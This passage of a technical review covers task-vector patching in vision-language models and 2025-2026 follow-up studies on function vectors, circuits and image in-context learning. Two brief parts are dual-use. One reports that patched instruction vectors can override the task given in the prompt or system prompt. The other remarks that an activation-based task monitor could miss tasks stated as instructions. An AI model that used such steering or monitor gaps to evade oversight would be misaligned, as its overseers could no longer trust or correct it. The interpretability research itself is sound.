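Patched text examples again score highest, but they beat prompting with text examples by only 6 points, compared with 33 on the original six tasks. With 100 test queries per task, a 6-point difference could be partly chance. More notably, prompting with text examples works well here, and even beats prompting with image examples by 11 points. Whether text examples fail in the prompt therefore depends heavily on the task. One reason may be that these answers describe something visible in the picture, so a model that tends to name what the picture shows is already close to doing the task. The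 detailed descriptions may also help the model connect the text examples with the image query.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues put one task in the prompt and patched in an instruction vector for a different one. The paper's first version gave only examples of this. With a prompt about what was on top of the meat and a patched instruction about the green vegetable, the model answered "broccoli". But with a prompt about the colour of a van and a patched instruction about its manufacturer, the model still gave the colour. They concluded that the patched task often overrides the one in the prompt, but that patching can fail when the patched task is the harder of the two.

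The scored test in the 2025 version has four settings: three with 1,000 images each and a fourth, on outside knowledge, with 148. Luo and colleagues compare patching with putting the second instruction in the system prompt, the part of the input normally reserved for general instructions. The table gives the share of answers that attempt the second task.

| Kind of task | First task only | Second task in system prompt | Second task patched |
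|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the image | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Formatting, such as all capitals or JSON | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Creative, such as inventing a book title | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| Questions needing outside knowledge | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

Patching outperformed the system prompt in every setting, by 10 points for formatting and 27 to 59 points elsewhere. But the system prompt is a weak baseline, since it had almost no effect except on formatting. Luo and colleagues suggest that it did better there because a model can often follow two formatting instructions at once. For both kinds of question, patching still failed to redirect the model in more than half of cases.

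OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each answer attempted the first task, the second, both or neither, and "both" counted as a success, so the scores also don't measure whether the answers are correct. Even with no second task, 8–15% of the answers counted as successes, so that many percentage points of each score may be unrelated to the patch. In their impact statement, Luo and colleagues say that adapting a VLM to a newly introduced task often lowers accuracy, and they advise more testing before anyone uses it in critical applications.

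Patching also takes less time and memory than a long prompt. With 30 detailed text examples, a run took 2.20 seconds with prompting and 0.20 seconds with patching, about the same as the 0.19 seconds for the query alone. Memory use fell from 20.02 to 8.21 gigabytes. These figures exclude computing the vector, which requires a similar amount of computation to prompting but happens only once. Storing the processed examples for reuse could also avoid much of the repeated computation, though they would still take up memory.

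In the revised limitations section, Luo and colleagues also dropped their acknowledgment that they had measured improvements from text to images but not from images to text, although the underlying results haven't changed.

### Why the representations might align

In both versions, Luo and colleagues say they have no definitive explanation for the alignment. On their project page, they argue that a model needs some form of compression because users can specify the same task in many ways. That would make a shared representation useful, but it doesn't explain how training produces one. They cite two hypotheses from earlier work.

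One possibility is that language and perception have a similar structure, so a model trained on text learns relations between concepts that resemble the relations between the things themselves. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested this by comparing language models' representations of colour words with a colour space whose distances reflect human perception. The two structures were similar, but Abdou and colleagues consider a complete match unlikely because many things besides perception shape language. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) taught text-only models to connect some words to a representation of a simple world, and the models generalised to several concepts they had not been taught. If this holds more widely, a late-fusion VLM may need only modest training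 to connect pictures to concepts its language model already has.

The other hypothesis is that models converge as they grow. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) found that larger vision and language models agree more about which items are similar, and proposed that they are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the evidence is much weaker than it seemed. The original test took 1,024 image-caption pairs, found each pair's ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model and a language model, and measured how many were the same. In Koepke and colleagues' own run, the overlap fell from 13.5% with 1,024 pairs to 0.8% when neighbours could come from 15 million. They conclude that the models agree on broad categories but not on finer distinctions. Broad agreement might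 be enough to explain Luo's results, because naming a capital and naming a flavour are very different tasks.

More recent evidence favours a closer match. For each word, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds the internal vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately maps one model's vectors onto another's, including those for words left out of the fitting. When the experimenters added a rotated vector from a text-only model to a VLM's internal representation of part of an image, the VLM's output named a different object in that part. This resembles cross-modal patching, but the vectors stand for words and objects, not tasks.

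Both hypotheses mainly concern models trained separately on text or images. The VLMs that Luo and colleagues studied were also trained on text and images together, which rewards them for producing the right text from either kind of input. This joint training could align the task vectors even if separately trained models did not converge.

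## Later tests in language and vision-language models, 2025 and 2026

Luo and colleagues concluded that a VLM forms similar task vectors from text examples, image examples and instructions. Later studies are relevant to parts of this claim, but most used other methods and tasks, and some tested only language models.

### Instructions and examples in language models

In May 2025, Davidson and colleagues asked whether a language model represents a task in the same way from an instruction as from examples. They used function vectors, which Todd and colleagues had built only from examples. Todd's method uses prompts with shuffled labels to find the important attention heads. An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues replaced the instruction with uninformative text to which the model assigned about the same probability. They used tokens sampled from the model, passages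 from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks.

They took the 20 heads with the largest effect for each kind of prompt, using about 50 of Todd's tasks. The two lists shared 7 heads in the Llama-3.2-3B models and 4 in the Llama-3.1-8B models. This is well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B would usually share none, but most of the heads still differ. In the best models, the instruction vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. Adding the vectors from both kinds of prompt usually worked better than adding one, which suggests that they carry partly different information. In some models, though, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so some of the benefit may just come from a stronger intervention.

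Davidson and colleagues concluded that instructions and examples do not produce a common task representation through function vectors. This may be compatible with the cross-modal results, in which instruction vectors and example vectors both made Idefics2 do the task. Luo and colleagues copied the whole activation, whereas Davidson and colleagues looked at which heads contributed to it. Different heads can add similar content, and the later layers receive only the total. Patching can also work without the two kinds of vector being identical.

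Davidson and colleagues did not test Hendel's task vectors, the kind used in the cross-modal experiments. They also note that a common representation may exist even though their method did not find one. Their tasks were simple, and their models had at most 8 billion parameters.

Function vectors worked less well in settings unlike the ones they came from. Davidson and colleagues expect this to make tasks hard to identify in realistic prompts, which may mix instructions with examples, give the model a role to play or deliberately disguise the task. A detector built from examples to monitor a model's activations could miss the same task when a user states it as an instruction.

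Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found much more overlap by choosing the heads differently. They applied the logit lens to each attention head's output and kept the heads whose output decoded to words describing the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head's output decoded to "cities" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for a list of country-capital pairs. Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of these heads were the same for both kinds of prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is one of the models in which Davidson and colleagues found only 4 of 20 heads in common.

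The 73% figure depends on a loose criterion, since a head qualified if one of its top ten words matched a prepared list in at least 10% of the prompts. The patching results are more persuasive. Yang and colleagues copied the scaled-up average outputs of these heads into prompts that contained only the query. Outputs from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts, whereas outputs from a related task did not. The effect ranged from about 10% to 90% of task performance. A language model therefore probably has some heads that represent a task similarly whether the prompt contains instructions or examples, and others that respond mainly to one kind of prompt.

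Yang and colleagues also found that these heads were less active in prompts that led to wrong answers, and that strengthening the heads' output corrected some of those answers. A weak task signal might also explain why Idefics2 named a flag's country when the text examples called for the country's capital, but this is a guess because Yang and colleagues tested only language models.

### Separate circuits for text and images

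A circuit is a small set of model components that is sufficient for a task. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared circuits for matched text and image tasks in Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. The five tasks were counting objects, doing arithmetic, naming the colour of an object in a given position, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene. Each task used essentially the same question text in both versions and changed only the data, for example from a list of objects to a picture of them.

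For each task, they estimated the importance of every attention head and every neuron at each position, then looked for the smallest set of components with a faithfulness above 80%. Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's performance a circuit $c$ preserves:

$$F(c) = \frac{D(c) - D(\varnothing)}{D(\text{full}) - D(\varnothing)}$$

Here $D(c)$ is how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to an alternative when only the components in $c$ work normally. $D(\varnothing)$ is the same quantity when no components work normally.

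On average, the text and image circuits shared only about 18% of their components. Corrected for chance, the overlap was close to zero at the data, 12% at the question and 38% at the last token, where the model produces its answer. The low overlap at the question is surprising because the question's wording was almost the same in both versions.

Nikankin and colleagues then swapped parts of the circuits, for instance running the text task with the question components from the image circuit and vice versa. Swapping the question or answer components had little effect on faithfulness, but swapping the data components reduced it to the level of randomly chosen components. Different question or answer components can evidently do the same job, which is also a reason to be cautious in interpreting the small number of heads that Davidson and colleagues found in common.

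These results support, but only indirectly, the idea that a VLM handles a task in much the same way for text and images once it has read the data. The swaps changed which components were active but did not move activations between modalities. Each question also stated the task in words, so the model never had to infer it from text or image examples.

The study by Nikankin and colleagues may help explain why vectors from image examples are weaker. The activations for image tokens became similar to those for the matching text only in later layers, after much of the information had already moved to other positions. When they copied the later activations back into earlier layers, accuracy on image tasks rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about a third of the gap with text. This fits the suggestion by Luo and colleagues that image examples require an extra recognition step.

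### Visual relations and sums of task vectors

Each of the six tasks in the cross-modal experiments calls for a different kind of answer, so a vector could work by specifying only that kind. Tasks based on visual relations avoid this problem. The answer is always an object, so the vector has to specify the relation. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, first posted in October 2025, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) gave OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL pictures in which one named object had a certain relation to another, such as being above it or to its left. The model had to infer the relation from these examples and name the right object in a new picture.

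Function vectors extracted in the usual way helped little. On synthetic pictures of unfamiliar objects, Qwen3-VL scored 23.3% with the vector and 21.3% with four examples in the prompt, while picking one of the five other objects at random would score 20%. Accuracy reached 72.2% only after Fu and colleagues trained the vector on 1,000 further examples, leaving the model's weights unchanged. A single vector can therefore make the model apply a relation, but this result does not show that the model forms such a vector from examples on its own. Every example and query included a picture, so the study did not test transfer from text to images.

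Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026), in *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether task vectors for simple tasks add up to vectors for more complex ones. The simple tasks concerned one attribute of an object in a picture, such as its colour or shape, and the complex ones concerned two. As in Hendel's method, they ended the prompt with a dummy query and saved the activation at the last token. But they then added the vectors to the activation in the new run instead of replacing it:

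$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + \theta_{\text{colour}} + \theta_{\text{shape}}$$

On ten pairs of attributes in synthetic scenes, IDEFICS-8B averaged 73.5% with three examples in the prompt. It scored 68.5% with a vector from examples of the complex task, 66.5% with the sum of the two simple vectors and 38.6% with the sum of two randomly chosen ones. Some results were unstable, with a standard deviation of 39 points across three runs for the complex-task vector on shape and position. The sums were worse substitutes for the complex-task vector in Qwen2-VL and worst in LLaVA-1.5, which Luo and colleagues had not tested with image examples.

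The work of Shi and colleagues extends the method, because it suggests that vectors for simple tasks can serve as building blocks. They took every vector from examples with pictures and added it to a run that also had a picture, so they didn't test transfer between modalities.

### Why image examples lag behind text examples

In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, Wang and Li (2026) built a task in which the model must find the odd one out. Each scene contains an object with an unusual colour and one with an unusual shape, and the examples indicate which attribute to report. The text version describes the scene, and the image version shows it. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

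| Model | Text, no examples | Text, four examples | Images, no examples | Images, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8 | 88.4 | 45.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0 | 80.5 | 43.6 | 76.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.4 | 91.4 | 44.6 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.0 | 89.7 | 48.0 | 78.8 |

With four examples, the gap between text and images ranges from 25 points in the smaller Qwen model to 4 in the larger one. The 25-point gap is somewhat uncertain because Wang and Li elsewhere report 69.1% instead of 63.6% for what looks like the same setting.

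To find the cause, Wang and Li examined attention in the image version. In the middle layers, the answer in each example attended strongly to the correct object in its picture, even when the model then got the query wrong. But the query's last token barely attended to the examples until later layers, where the link between answers and objects had become less clear. They conclude that the model works out the task in the middle layers but doesn't reliably apply it to the query.

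This would fit the 2024 experiments, where text examples contained a usable task vector but the prompted model often just named what was in the picture. Patching puts the vector directly at the query's last token, so the model no longer has to move it there. However, Wang and Li tested image queries only with image examples, not text examples, and patching had made Idefics2 less accurate in that condition. If the main problem were a failure to apply the task, patching should have helped there too.

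Their interventions were inconclusive. When they made the models spread attention evenly over the image tokens, accuracy in most models fell close to the level without examples. But it fell to zero in Gemma-3-27B, which suggests that the intervention can disrupt more than the use of examples. They also tried to fix the problem by making the query's attention to the example pictures more like the example answers' attention to those pictures. This improved accuracy by at most 1.1 points across four datasets and four models. Either the fix was too crude or the failure to apply the task accounts for only a small part of the gap.

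A broader comparison from September 2026 suggests that models have difficulty with the images themselves. Xue, Lu and colleagues (2026) created 38 tasks on sequences of shapes in *TwinICL*, such as picking the second shape, counting the shapes or reversing their order. Each task has a text version that lists the shapes' names and an image version that shows the shapes. They tested six models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. With 16 examples, accuracy was 12 to 29 points lower for images than for text, and 20 points lower on average. On some of the tasks with small gaps, the models were close to guessing in both versions.

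Xue and colleagues then tested GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on five of the tasks and stated the rule in some of the prompts. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

| Prompt | GPT-5.4, text | GPT-5.4, images | Qwen3.5, text | Qwen3.5, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, no examples | 100.0 | 81.0 | 97.6 | 45.4 |
| Rule and 16 inputs without answers | 100.0 | 65.8 | 97.0 | 54.6 |
| Rule and 16 examples | 100.0 | 93.2 | 97.8 | 70.4 |
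| 16 examples, no rule | 67.8 | 59.4 | 64.8 | 38.2 |

Both models did worse with images than with text on all five tasks, even when they were given the rule and no examples. For GPT-5.4, the average gap was 19 points with the rule alone and 8 points with examples alone. Difficulty in learning a task from image examples therefore can't fully explain the gap. Inferring the rule can also be hard in text. When the task was to rotate seven shapes by two places, GPT-5.4 scored 100% on text with the rule alone but 13% with 16 examples and no rule.

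The two models recovered almost completely when Xue and colleagues combined an instruction to infer the shared rule, extra reasoning before the answer, and captions naming the shapes in each picture. Accuracy on images rose to 100% for GPT-5.4 and 97% for Qwen3.5. Adding the captions last raised Qwen3.5's accuracy by 35 points, which is good evidence that much of its difficulty was in recognising the shapes.

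Recognition seems to matter less in Wang and Li's task. Without examples, the prompt does not specify whether to report the odd colour or the odd shape, so the expected score is about 50% at best. The models reached 44–48% with images, so they must have recognised at least one of the two attributes fairly well. Reading a sequence of up to 11 shapes in order is probably harder, so the main obstacle may vary by task. Neither study patched task vectors, and neither combined text examples with an image query, the case where patching most outperformed prompting in 2024.

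### Transfer from text in newer models

Two studies from 2026 transferred vectors from text into the processing of images in newer VLMs, although the vectors did not encode tasks in Hendel's sense. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) builds on the idea that a VLM can use vectors from the language model it was built on. The researchers run a model on questions and their answers, with and without the written reasoning in between. They average the difference in activations at the answer to get a "reasoning vector", which they add to the VLM's activations.

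Vectors from the original language models raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 66.6% to 68.3% in Qwen2.5-VL and from 67.8% to 69.0% in InternVL2.5. Vectors from the VLMs themselves gave smaller improvements, to 67.5% and 68.3%. Three of the benchmarks contain only text. On the three with images, the language-model vectors raised accuracy by 0.3 to 2.3 points, even though they came from text problems. The result agrees in direction with the 2024 finding that a language model's task vectors work at least as well in the VLM as the VLM's own. But the effects are small, and a vector for better reasoning in general is quite different from one for naming a capital.

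In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared vectors for six emotions, such as anger and fear, in Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B. They derived a separate set of vectors from each of three collections of stories and four collections of pictures, mostly of faces. Within each model, text-derived and image-derived vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15–0.31. But adding either kind to the image tokens of new faces changed the model's reading of the emotion by a similar amount.

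This supports the earlier caution that successful patching doesn't show that text and images produce the same vector. The similarity figures may not apply to task vectors. Xing and colleagues averaged over story tokens or image tokens and removed what the six emotions had in common, whereas Luo and colleagues took every vector from a colon token and kept the whole vector.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no direct replication of the six-task experiment on newer models on arXiv. The evidence that task vectors from text examples work on image queries still comes mainly from LLaVA-v1.5, Mantis-Fuyu and Idefics2. It is also unclear whether newer VLMs still do badly on prompts that combine text examples with an image query. If they handle such prompts well, patching may no longer have much advantage over prompting, even if the vectors still transfer.
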